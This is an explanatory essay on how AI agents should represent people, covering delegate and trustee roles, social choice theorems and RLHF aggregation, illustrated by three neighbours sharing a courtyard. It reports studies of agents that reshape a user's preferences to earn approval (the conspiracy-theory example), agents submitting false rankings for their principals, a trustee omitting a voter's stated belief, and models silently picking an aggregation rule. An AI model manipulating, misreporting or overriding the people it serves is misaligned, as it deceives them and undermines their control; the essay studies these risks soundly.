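An agent acting as a delegate follows its principal's expressed view, so it has nothing to follow when she has none. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects this to an old dispute about political representatives. In 1774, Edmund Burke told voters in Bristol that a member of Parliament owes them his own judgment as well as his hard work. On his view, a representative who gives up his judgment to suit his constituents' opinion betrays them. A representative who uses his own judgment, as Burke wanted, is now called a trustee.

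The main objection to trustees is that they replace the people they represent. If Burke's judgment prevails whenever he and his constituents in Bristol disagree, Parliament hears his view instead of theirs. They also have to trust that he is judging their interests and not just following his own opinions. AI agents make this worse because one model can serve millions of people. Ana, Ben and Chloe might all have the same trustee, whereas Bristol and its neighbours sent different men to Parliament.

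A delegate can't avoid judgment when its principal has no settled view. If Ana has never thought about a question, her delegate has to predict what she would say, and its prediction may depend on how it imagines asking her.

The law takes a middle position for human agents. Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that an agent has implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require, and must act only for the principal's benefit. Someone who tells an agent to send a document overnight has left the choice of courier to the agent. This works when the principal has set a goal and the agent has to choose the means, but it is less helpful when the goal itself is unsettled.

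### What happened when models acted as trustees

Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles by having four models vote for 100 invented Americans, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. The delegate prompts asked how the person would vote. The trustee prompts asked the model to score, from 0 to 100, how good a yes and a no would be for that person. Some asked for a short-term and a long-term score, and the researchers combined these as

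U = α × (short-term score) + (1 − α) × (long-term score),

with the vote going to whichever option had the higher U. Other prompts asked for scores over six five-year periods, with later periods discounted.

One example is Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude Sonnet scored a yes vote on universal healthcare at 55 for her short-term interests and 70 for her long-term interests, and a no vote at 75 and 50. The trustee votes yes if α, the weight on short-term interests, is below 0.5, and no if it is above. The delegate voted no. Even with these scores, somebody still has to decide how much Maria's long-term interests count, and that decision can change the trustee's vote.

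Ten of the policies were contested, such as increasing immigration or tightening abortion laws. Experts broadly agreed on five, which concerned carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride and vaccination. The researchers also worded each policy the opposite way, and asked every model for its own view without giving it a biography.

On the contested policies, the delegates' votes matched the model's own view 57–65% of the time, depending on the model. The votes of trustees that gave most weight to the long term matched it 72–83% of the time. Most of the movement came from Republican and lower-income voters. Agreement with the model's view rose from 19% to 62% among Republicans and fell slightly among Democrats, from 92% to 86%. On the policies with expert agreement, three of the four models moved towards the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example,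 rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

The second result may not count in favour of trustees, because the models already agreed with the experts on almost every one of those policies. The experiment can't rule out that the trustees were moving towards the models' own views in both cases. A better test would use questions on which a model's first answer is wrong.

The trustees were also sensitive to wording. Acting as a trustee, GPT-4o mini supported keeping tariffs low on behalf of every voter, but when the policy was worded as raising tariffs, it supported that on behalf of 97% of the same voters. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model is too weak to give reliable scores. If an agent takes over a judgment because its principal's answers change with the wording, it needs to show that its own answers stay the same across wordings.

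Another example shows that a trustee can leave out its principal's beliefs. Margaret, one of 100 invented voters, is a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a government pension for everyone over 65 because of that belief. As her trustee, it voted in favour because the money would help with her medical bills and family. It didn't mention self-reliance in its reasoning. Since the voters are invented, nobody can ask them which votes they would endorse.

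### An agent that changes what its principal wants

Whichever role an agent plays, its developer needs a way to score it, and the principal's satisfaction is an obvious measure. If Ana's agent scores higher when she is happier with its decisions, it can raise its score by making better decisions or by making her easier to please.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this into mathematical form. Their reward function depends on θ, the person's state of mind, and the agent's actions can change θ. An agent that maximises satisfaction as the person feels it at each moment is maximising

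R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …,

where aₜ is its action at step t and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that step. (The full version also includes the situation in which the agent acts.)

In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one and scores it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. After n steps the total is −100 + 100(n − 1), which is higher than the score of 0 for doing nothing from the third step onwards. A system that maximises this total would therefore convert Bob, even though he objected at the start and even if it had no intent to manipulate him.

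A developer could change whose opinion counts, but each of the eight options that Carroll and colleagues compare has a flaw. These four show the range:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Bob's at each moment | The agent changes him and collects his later approval |
| Bob's at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | The agent holds him to views that he would have outgrown |
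| Every Bob he could become, who must all find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

An agent that serves a person's initial preferences can still influence that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves the ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Making the agent plan only one step ahead removes some kinds of manipulation, but not clickbait, because clickbait is rewarded immediately.

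These are toy examples, so they show that the incentive can exist but not how often it affects real agents. They also don't show which influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems fine. For example, a teacher who gets a reluctant child through the first month of piano lessons also accepts early complaints in return for later approval.

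Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that aligning an AI with people's preferences has to include governing how it shapes those preferences. They regard influence as normal and unavoidable, since even a question can change what someone wants. They object that the strictest rule in the table would usually recommend doing nothing. Instead, they would let an agent pursue a person's well-being within limits, including limits on how much conflict it creates between her layers of preference and how much she would object, looking back, to how her preferences had developed. These layers run from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to lasting values.

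Bob's case exposes a weakness in the second limit, because after his conversion he is glad it happened. Protecting him would depend mostly on Kanwal and Tran's other requirements, that preferences stay grounded in accurate beliefs and protected from manipulation. Someone would still have to measure all this and set the tolerances. Their proposal outlines what to control, but it has not yet been tested experimentally.

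### Ana and the festival

Suppose Chloe's agent proposes that the courtyard host bands for a neighbourhood festival from Friday evening to Sunday night. Ben and Chloe are in favour. Ana has never considered the idea, but by now she has told her agent, and nobody else, about her observance. That settles Friday evening, and her agent can object to it without giving a reason. She has no settled view on the rest of the weekend, and her agent has four options for handling it.

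The agent can abstain, which avoids inventing a preference and is the closest option to the inaction that Carroll and colleagues use as their baseline. But inaction isn't neutral when other people are deciding. If Ana's agent abstains on Saturday and Sunday, Ben and Chloe win by two votes to none and she gets two days of bands. Abstaining is most useful if it can delay the decision until she has had time to think.

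The agent can ask her, but her answer may depend on the wording. "Would you like bands here on Saturday?" and "How much would the organisers have to pay you to put up with it?" may bring out different answers, since the second draws attention to money, as pricing did for the students. The agent should describe the available options, including how loud the bands are and when they stop, and let her choose. If the decision matters enough to justify a second question, the agent could ask her the next day to imagine the Sunday morning after the first night. If her answers conflict, it should record the conflict and the wording of both questions rather than average the answers into a preference she never expressed.

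A third option is to act on a reversible default, such as accepting bands on Saturday until ten, this year only. This makes sense if the stakes are low or Ana can't reply in time. The arrangement can be changed later, but Ana can't get that Saturday back. The festival may also change her preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. Living through a festival that her agent chose might have a similar effect, so Ana's being content afterwards doesn't prove that the agent judged her correctly beforehand. Because people rarely correct their agents, the permission should expire unless she renews it.

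Finally, the agent can infer an answer from Ana's deeper values and show her its reasoning before it replies. It might write that, because she wants to stay on good terms with her neighbours and has said she doesn't mind music on most evenings, it proposes to accept Saturday until ten and refuse Sunday. Ana can then correct a premise ("Sunday is fine, but I work on Saturday") as well as the conclusion. The agent uses its judgment as a trustee would, but Ana still makes the decision. If Margaret's agent had done this, she could have noticed that its argument left out self-reliance and added it.

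A proposal also steers Ana toward an answer, and she may approve it because it sounds reasonable. The agent can reduce this risk by showing her a different conclusion that her values would also support, such as turning down the whole weekend because she needs the rest. It also has to describe the festival honestly. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, call sycophancy and paternalism mirror images, since the first means deceiving people to win their approval and the second means deceiving them for their own good. They argue that honesty should limit what an AI may do, however good the outcome of deceiving someone would be. Ana's agent must not play down the noise to get a quick yes, or exaggerate the noise because it thinks she needs her sleep.

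For this festival, showing Ana the inference seems best, because her values bear on the question without settling it and she can reply within a day. If she doesn't reply, the agent should ask the neighbours to wait, and fall back on the single Saturday only if they won't. If she replies that she still doesn't know, the agent should report that, even if the neighbours' voting procedure has no option for it.

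## What every rule for combining preferences gives up

Even if each of the three agents knows exactly what its principal wants and reports it honestly, the neighbours can still want incompatible things. They then need a rule for combining their preferences, and every such rule has a drawback that better inference can't remove.

### When the majority goes in circles

The neighbours want to do something together in the courtyard on Saturdays, and have suggested a supper, a film, or an evening of Ben's records.

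| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Supper | Film | Records |
| Ben | Film | Records | Supper |
| Chloe | Records | Supper | Film |

If the neighbours vote between supper and film, supper wins with Ana's and Chloe's votes. Film beats records with Ana's and Ben's votes, but records beat supper with Ben's and Chloe's. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Each neighbour has a consistent ranking, but whatever the agents pick, two of the three would rather have something else.

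Voting in rounds produces a winner but doesn't remove the problem, because whichever option enters last wins. If supper faces film first, supper wins and then loses to records. Chloe's agent could get her first choice by proposing that order.

Only 12 of the 216 ways in which three people can rank three options without ties produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more common with more people and more options if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

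The choice about Fridays doesn't produce a cycle, because its options lie on a scale from less music to more: quiet all evening, music until eight, music all evening. Each neighbour has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences along the same scale, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The three favourites here, in order, are quiet, music all evening and music all evening, so the median is music all evening. That option wins, and Ana doesn't get her quiet Friday even though the vote gives a consistent ranking.

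### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet found a flaw in one rule. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid such flaws. He considered rules that take everybody's ranking and return a ranking for the group, and set five conditions:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
3. If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
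4. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. There is no dictator, meaning nobody whose preference between two options always becomes the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are at least three options. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, shows why by taking a rule that meets the first four and finding the dictator. With the Saturday options, the argument runs like this:

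1. Suppose each neighbour puts records either first or last. Then the group must do the same. If it put records in the middle, say below film and above supper, imagine that all three neighbours came to prefer supper to film without moving records. Nobody would have changed their view of records against film or records against supper. By independence, the group would still rank film above records and records above supper, and therefore film above supper. But everybody would now prefer supper to film, so condition 3 requires the opposite.
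2. Start with all three neighbours putting records last, which means that the group does too. Let Ana, then Ben, then Chloe move records to first place. By the end, the group has records first. Records can't stop in the middle on the way, so one person's move must take them from the bottom of the group's ranking to the top. Say that person is Ben.
3. Now let Ben rank film first, records second and supper third, while Ana still has records first and Chloe still has them last. Everybody's view of film against records is the same as just before Ben's move, when the group had records last. The group therefore ranks film above records. Everybody's view of records against supper is the same as just after his move, so the group ranks records above supper. It follows that the group ranks film above supper, and nothing in this step depends on what Ana and Chloe think of those two. Ben's view prevails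 even if both of them disagree.

A short further step extends Ben's power to pairs that include records. Computers have checked this reasoning line by line: Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, formalises two of Geanakoplos's proofs. Any remaining argument is about the conditions, and each familiar way out drops one of them:

| Rule | What it gives up |
| --- | --- |
| Majority vote on every pair | The result can be a cycle |
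| Borda count (points for each place in a person's ranking) | Moving a third option can reverse the order of two others |
| The same fixed ranking, whatever people want | The group can go against a unanimous preference |
| Ben decides | Ben is a dictator |
| Majority vote, for single-peaked preferences only | The rule may fail for other preferences |

Independence is the easiest of these conditions to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes how little anyone has said to justify it. It gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election, where independence would require comparing Bush and Gore without considering how voters ranked Nader, even though he was on the ballot. Independence also discards the only evidence in a ranking of how strongly people hold their preferences. If Ana ranks five other options between quiet and music while Ben ranks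 the two next to each other, that suggests she cares more, but the evidence is weak because it depends on which other options are on the list. The Borda count uses this evidence, but doing so lets people manipulate the result.

### Agents that could lie for their principals

The neighbours may not need a full ranking. Demuynck (2026) points out in *Lecture 2* that a group often has to pick only one winner. A second impossibility theorem, proved independently by Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, covers this case. Suppose a rule always picks a single winner from people's rankings, accepts any rankings they submit, and allows at least three options to each win under some set of rankings. Then either one person is a dictator, or someone can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

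An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this works for the Borda count, adapted here to the Saturday plans. Dancing is now a fourth option, and each person's choices get four, three, two and one points, from first to last. Ana ranks supper, film, records, dancing. Ben and Chloe have changed their minds since the last vote and now both rank film, supper, records, dancing. Film wins with 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 points, against 10 for supper. But if Ana's agent falsely reports film as her last choice, film drops to 9 and supper wins.

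Ben's and Chloe's agents can do the same by putting supper last and moving the other two options up. If all three agents lie this way, film and records tie on 9 points each, with supper on 6. Each agent was trying to help its principal, but together they may have chosen records, which everybody actually ranks third.

An instruction to get Ana the best possible result therefore conflicts with a requirement that her agent deal honestly with third parties. When critics raised this problem with Jean-Charles de Borda, he reportedly answered that his scheme was for honest people. People also find it hard to lie effectively, because they need to know how others plan to vote and then work out which false ranking would help them. For some rules, that calculation is very hard in a large election. AI agents weaken this protection, because an agent that can infer its own principal's preferences can probably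 make a fair guess at Ben's, and with four options, it has only 24 rankings to try.

A designer could instead train a rule to leave little to gain from lying. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review auctions and voting rules that developers train like neural networks. For auctions, a common method penalises regret, which is the most that a participant could gain by misreporting while everybody else's report stays the same:

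regret = max u(false report) − u(true report),

where u is her utility, according to her true preferences, from what the rule then decides. If the best lie gets Ana supper instead of film, her regret is the difference between the two for her. The difficulty is in finding the best lie. An and Du warn that the search can miss it, so a mechanism may look honest in training and fail against somebody who searches harder. Capable agents acting for people with money at stake would search harder.

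The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options, or when everyone has single-peaked preferences along a known scale and the median favourite wins. On Fridays, Ana's agent can't gain by lying, because the median stays at music all evening whatever it reports. The neighbours could adopt the median rule and trust every report, but it wouldn't help Ana.

### Two rights and one book

So far, everyone has had an equal claim to a say in every choice, but some choices seem to belong to one person. Amartya Sen's examples are whether your walls are pink or white, and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Your neighbours' views about your walls should not count, even if most of them have one. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen showed that even what he called an extremely weak form of this idea conflicts with respect for unanimous preferences.

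His characters are a prude and a lewd man, and there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy it, but he would enjoy Prude's having to read it even more. Three comparisons settle what the group should prefer:

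- "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude reads, so the choice between them belongs to Prude. He prefers that nobody does.
- "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd reads, so that choice belongs to Lewd. He prefers to read it.
- Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the group must prefer it too.

Together, these rankings form a cycle in which nobody reading the book is better than Prude reading it, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. If nobody reads the book, the group overrides Lewd's right. If Prude reads it, the group overrides Prude's right. If Lewd reads it, both men would have preferred that Prude read it.

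Sen proved that this can happen under any rule that accepts all preferences, follows unanimous ones, and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. This result is in some respects more troubling than Arrow's. It doesn't use independence, the condition people most readily give up. Measuring how strongly the two men feel wouldn't help either, because neither a right nor a unanimous preference depends on intensity. And when Lewd reads the book, the group overrides a preference that the two men share.

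Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. Prude has the right not to read the book, but he can foresee that if he uses it, Lewd will use his own right and read the book, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude does better by waiving his right and reading it himself. This removes the cycle and makes "Prude reads it" the chosen outcome. Lewd has no reason to waive his right, because it saves him from his worst outcome. The result is consistent, but Prude reads a book he didn't want to read in order to keep Lewd from reading it.

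Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that rights should not be part of the group's ranking. On his view, people exercise their rights first, which rules out some outcomes, and the group then chooses among the rest. Prude decides not to read the book, and Lewd decides to read it. Only one outcome is left, so there is no vote and no cycle. But both men would still prefer the outcome in which Prude reads it, so Nozick keeps the rights by giving up the guarantee that the group will follow a unanimous preference.

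Perhaps the two men could make a deal in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Prude would still prefer that nobody read it, and would agree only to stop Lewd from reading it. An account quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) describes this deal, but mistakenly calls the result their joint first preference. The deal would be hard to enforce, because Prude could turn the pages without reading them. Checking would require somebody to supervise his private reading, which the right was supposed to prevent. A separate question is whether agents should bargain over their principals' rights at all.

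Another response is to leave out preferences about other people's private affairs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls meddlesome preferences. Better inference makes this more pressing, because an agent that knew everything Ben wanted would know his opinion of how Ana spends her evenings indoors, as well as his opinion of noise, and somebody would have to decide whether the first one counts. The courtyard example shows how hard it is to separate private affairs from shared ones. Ana's view of Ben's music is meddlesome if he listens on headphones in his own flat, but not if he plays it through speakers in the courtyard all three share. In the shared courtyard, his view of her wish for quiet isn't meddlesome either.

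Nozick's idea still suggests a practical rule. The neighbours could agree that each of them may choose one evening a week when the courtyard stays quiet, and vote only on the rest. Ana could keep Fridays quiet without explaining why or proving how much they matter to her. But Ben and Chloe could protect two more evenings for no good reason, and the neighbours would have to agree on what each person may decide alone before they could vote on anything else.

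### Counting how much people care

The neighbours could use scores instead of rankings to reflect how much more Ana cares about Fridays. Suppose Ana gives quiet 10 and music 0, while Ben and Chloe each give quiet 0 and music 1.

| Rule | Quiet | Music | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add the scores | 10 | 2 | Quiet |
| Rescale each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, then add | 1 | 2 | Music |
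| Majority vote | 1 | 2 | Music |

The same scores can produce different results under different rules. Adding them counts one of Ana's points the same as one of Ben's. It also rewards exaggeration, because Ben's agent could secure music by claiming that he scores it 100. Rescaling prevents this because no score can exceed 1, but it also erases the difference between a religious observance and a mild liking for music.

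The neighbours can recover some of that difference by deciding on a whole week at once. Suppose Ana cares only about Friday, when she gives quiet 10 points, while Ben and Chloe each give music 1 point every evening. Over the week, Ana's scores range from 0 to 10 and Ben's and Chloe's from 0 to 7. After rescaling, Friday is worth 1 to Ana and 1/7 to each of the others, so quiet wins on Friday by 1 to 2/7, and music wins on the other six evenings. Under this rule, Ana gets her quiet Friday only if the agents decide the evenings together rather than one at a time. The result still assumes that it is fair to give each person's whole week equal weight.

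Another rule is to have people grade each option on a shared scale from "terrible" to "excellent" and choose the option with the highest median grade. This rule can satisfy versions of all five of Arrow's conditions. But suppose Ana grades quiet "excellent" and music "terrible", while the other two grade quiet "acceptable" and music "good". The median is "acceptable" for quiet and "good" for music, so music wins. The median for music would be "good" whatever grade Ana gave it, so the strength of her dislike has no effect on the result.

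### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955. He assumed that each person chooses between gambles as expected utility theory requires, that the group does so too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. For the courtyard, this means

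W = w₁·u(Ana) + w₂·u(Ben) + w₃·u(Chloe),

plus a constant that never affects a decision. If the group must also prefer whatever everybody prefers, it can't give everyone a weight of zero or count everyone negatively.

A coin toss shows why the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the three neighbours' utilities. If a coin decides between quiet and music, each neighbour's utility for the toss is the average of her utilities for the two, and the group's utility must likewise be the average of its own two. The group's utility can also depend only on the neighbours' utilities, because the group must be indifferent between two options whenever all the neighbours are. A quantity that depends only on three others, and averages whenever they do, must be linear in them.

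But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Using Ana's scores of 10 and 0 with equal weights gives the same result as rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1 and giving Ana ten times the weight of the others. Rescaling with equal weights also satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, but the result is music. So the theorem supports adding utilities, but choosing between quiet and music still requires comparing Ana's utility with Ben's.

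Harsanyi thought that people could make such comparisons. He suggested imagining an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Chloe, with that person's tastes and circumstances, and asking which rule you would prefer. Most people would probably choose quiet. Arrow thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, because nothing settles how much stronger one preference must be to outweigh an opposite one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen showed that even measuring exactly how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't avoid an impossibility result unless those measurements can be compared between people.

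Sen and, later, John Weymark objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent a person's choices between gambles, while her well-being might follow some other scale. If her well-being were the square root of her utility, for instance, her choices would be the same, but adding up people's utilities would not give their total well-being. In 1967, Peter Diamond questioned whether a group should treat gambles as an individual does. Suppose Ben and Chloe both want to choose Saturday's records and care equally. Under a sum with equal weights, giving Ben the choice is exactly as good as tossing a coin for it, but many people think the coin is fairer.

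A decision often needs a much less precise comparison than this dispute suggests. With rescaled scores, quiet wins if the difference between quiet and music matters more than twice as much to Ana as to each of the others. A ratio of five gives the same result as a ratio of fifty, so nobody has to decide between them. Sen called this approach partial comparability. Someone who knew all three neighbours and knew about the observance could judge with some confidence whether the ratio is above two. The judgment is harder when the ratio could plausibly be on either side of two. An agent that reports a precise total in those cases hides that the total depends on a judgment.

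### Who picks the rule

Even when people's scores are comparable, adding them is only one way to combine them. Another common rule, least misery, picks the option whose lowest score is highest. Suppose Ana scores music until eight at 1 out of 10, because it spoils most of her observance, and Ben and Chloe each score it at 0.5. Its lowest score is then 0.5, while music all evening and quiet each have a lowest score of 0, so least misery picks music until eight. The rule is meant to protect whoever would be worst off, but here it picks a compromise that is almost worthless to Ana.

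People who ask an AI system to settle such a question rarely specify a rule. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated*, tested what three models do in that situation: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each request gave two people's ratings of five options and asked for one joint recommendation. Half of the 2,000 sets of ratings were random numbers, and half came from pairs of real users of a film-rating site who had rated the same five films. In 1,200 of the sets, adding the ratings and least misery led to different options. One example had these ratings:

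| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| You | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | **10** | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest | 0 | 2 | 1 | **4** | 2 |

Du presented every set in three versions. One didn't mention who should decide how to combine the ratings. In another, the user kept that decision and told the model to ask first if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the third, the user let the model choose an approach and asked it to say briefly which one it had used. The results below are for the 1,200 sets on which the two rules disagreed.

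| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Recommended one option** | | | |
| Nobody mentioned the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| The user kept the decision | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| The user let the model decide | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Recommendation matched the highest sum** | | | |
| Rule not mentioned, random ratings | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Rule not mentioned, film ratings | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
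| Model decides, random ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Model decides, film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other recommendations matched the least misery rule. In the example above, when the model could decide, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D.

The near-zero rates when the user kept the decision mostly show that the models followed a clear instruction. When both people had the same favourite, GPT recommended it every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 82.8%, so the models weren't simply refusing to answer. The first row is more worrying because the models nearly always made the choice themselves when nobody mentioned the rule, although they could lay out the alternatives when told to. A user who received only the recommendation might not realise that another reasonable rule would have changed it.

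The outcome then depended on the model and on details that ought not to matter. GPT matched the highest sum almost every time with random ratings, but only slightly more than half the time with film ratings. When Du repeated an identical request on a smaller set, Claude changed its recommendation in about 20% of cases, Qwen in 10% and GPT in 8%. When Du named the rule, all three models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials, so inability doesn't explain these differences. Letting the model decide moved Claude and Qwen towards the highest sum, but moved GPT away from it with random ratings. Some of that change may come from the request for an explanation, which only this version included.

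The audit covers a simpler problem than the courtyard's, with two people, a single exchange and explicit ratings. The film ratings came from people who had never planned to watch anything together. Both rules also treat one person's four stars as equal to another's, an assumption Arrow rejected.

Du's example also labels the two people "you" and "other", so the user who keeps the decision, or hands it to the model, is one of the two parties. An agent that asks only Ana how to combine the scores lets her choose the rule for all three neighbours. If it asks everyone, and each favours the rule that gives them the evening they want, Ana will choose adding the scores, while Ben and Chloe will choose a majority vote. A vote on which rule to use would then go two to one for Ben and Chloe.

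## What happens when many people's judgments train one model

Before Ana, Ben and Chloe choose a rule for combining their preferences about the courtyard, another such rule has already shaped their agents. The three agents may well run on the same language model, which its developer trained on the judgments of many people who have never met the neighbours. Those judgments affect what an agent does in situations its principal's profile doesn't cover, including how hard it presses a neighbour and which compromises it treats as fair.

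### From comparisons to a single reward

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how it works:

1. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives every response a score, to these choices.
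3. Further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the logit formula from the flat example with β = 1:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))),

where r(y) is the reward for response y. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

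The formula uses the same r for every annotator. A gap of 0.41 fits two populations equally well: one in which every annotator hesitates and picks the first response 60% of the time, and one in which 60% are certain that the first response is better and 40% are certain that it is worse. The method treats both as a single shared opinion reported with some noise.

The third step can then remove most traces of the disagreement. Training that reaches its exact optimum multiplies the odds of giving one response rather than another by exp(gap/λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, describe 0.1 as a common default for λ in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a close relative of RLHF that skips the separate reward model. With that weight, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58, so a model that initially gave the two responses equally often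 would then give the majority's favourite 98% of the time.

### How a majority's favourite can lose

Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's loud music, and the model has three possible responses: put up with it (A), suggest a finishing time (B), or complain to the landlord (C). Among the annotators, 60% rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but the reward model gives B the highest score.

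Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain this by "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions she followed. One of their examples is the day of the week. If Ana were an annotator, she would favour quiet on Fridays and not mind music on Tuesdays, and her choices would look inconsistent in data that didn't record the day.

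They prove that, when hidden context affects the choices, the learned rewards put responses in the order of their Borda counts. With two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, the average scores are:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for a response, averaged over its opponents, equals the response's actual average win rate. Raising a response's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so the response with the highest actual average must have the highest reward. That response also has the highest Borda count, because a response's Borda count is its average win rate on another scale.

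Only the averages have to match. Fitting the formula to the example gives rewards of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, which get every single pair wrong:

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Fitted model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B gains from its unanimous win over C. Without C, A would have beaten B 60 to 40. This matters for language models because a model generating the candidates may produce ten paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of a response can change the rewards of all the others. One fix is to give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but a developer then has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as near-copies.

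How developers clean the data can also change which response wins. According to the same survey, many developers reduce the annotators' choices on each pair to a single majority label before fitting the rewards. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. A wins two of these votes, B wins one and C wins none, so the model would now tell people to put up with the music.

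Whether B should have won depends on something that the rankings leave out. Both sets of scores below, out of 10, fit the rankings exactly:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First case** | | | |
| The 60% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| The 40% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | **9.4** | 2 |
| **Second case** | | | |
| The 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| The 40% | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Average | **9.2** | 4.6 | 3.6 |

In the first case, B is a sensible compromise that almost everyone likes and that a straight majority vote would have missed. In the second, choosing B means the majority loses nearly everything so that the rest can gain a little. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons like these can always rank the options by average utility. Halpern and colleagues note an old complaint that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and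 others hate.

Sometimes any compromise between users' preferences is a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, with mostly high-income users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Some poorer students then never learn how they could afford college, while the majority only saves a few seconds of reading. The chatbot could have told the two groups different things, but a single reward can't distinguish between them.

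### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio that they call distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility after training.

A method's distortion measures its worst result over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means the model always provides at least half the average utility that a developer who knew everyone's utilities could have achieved.

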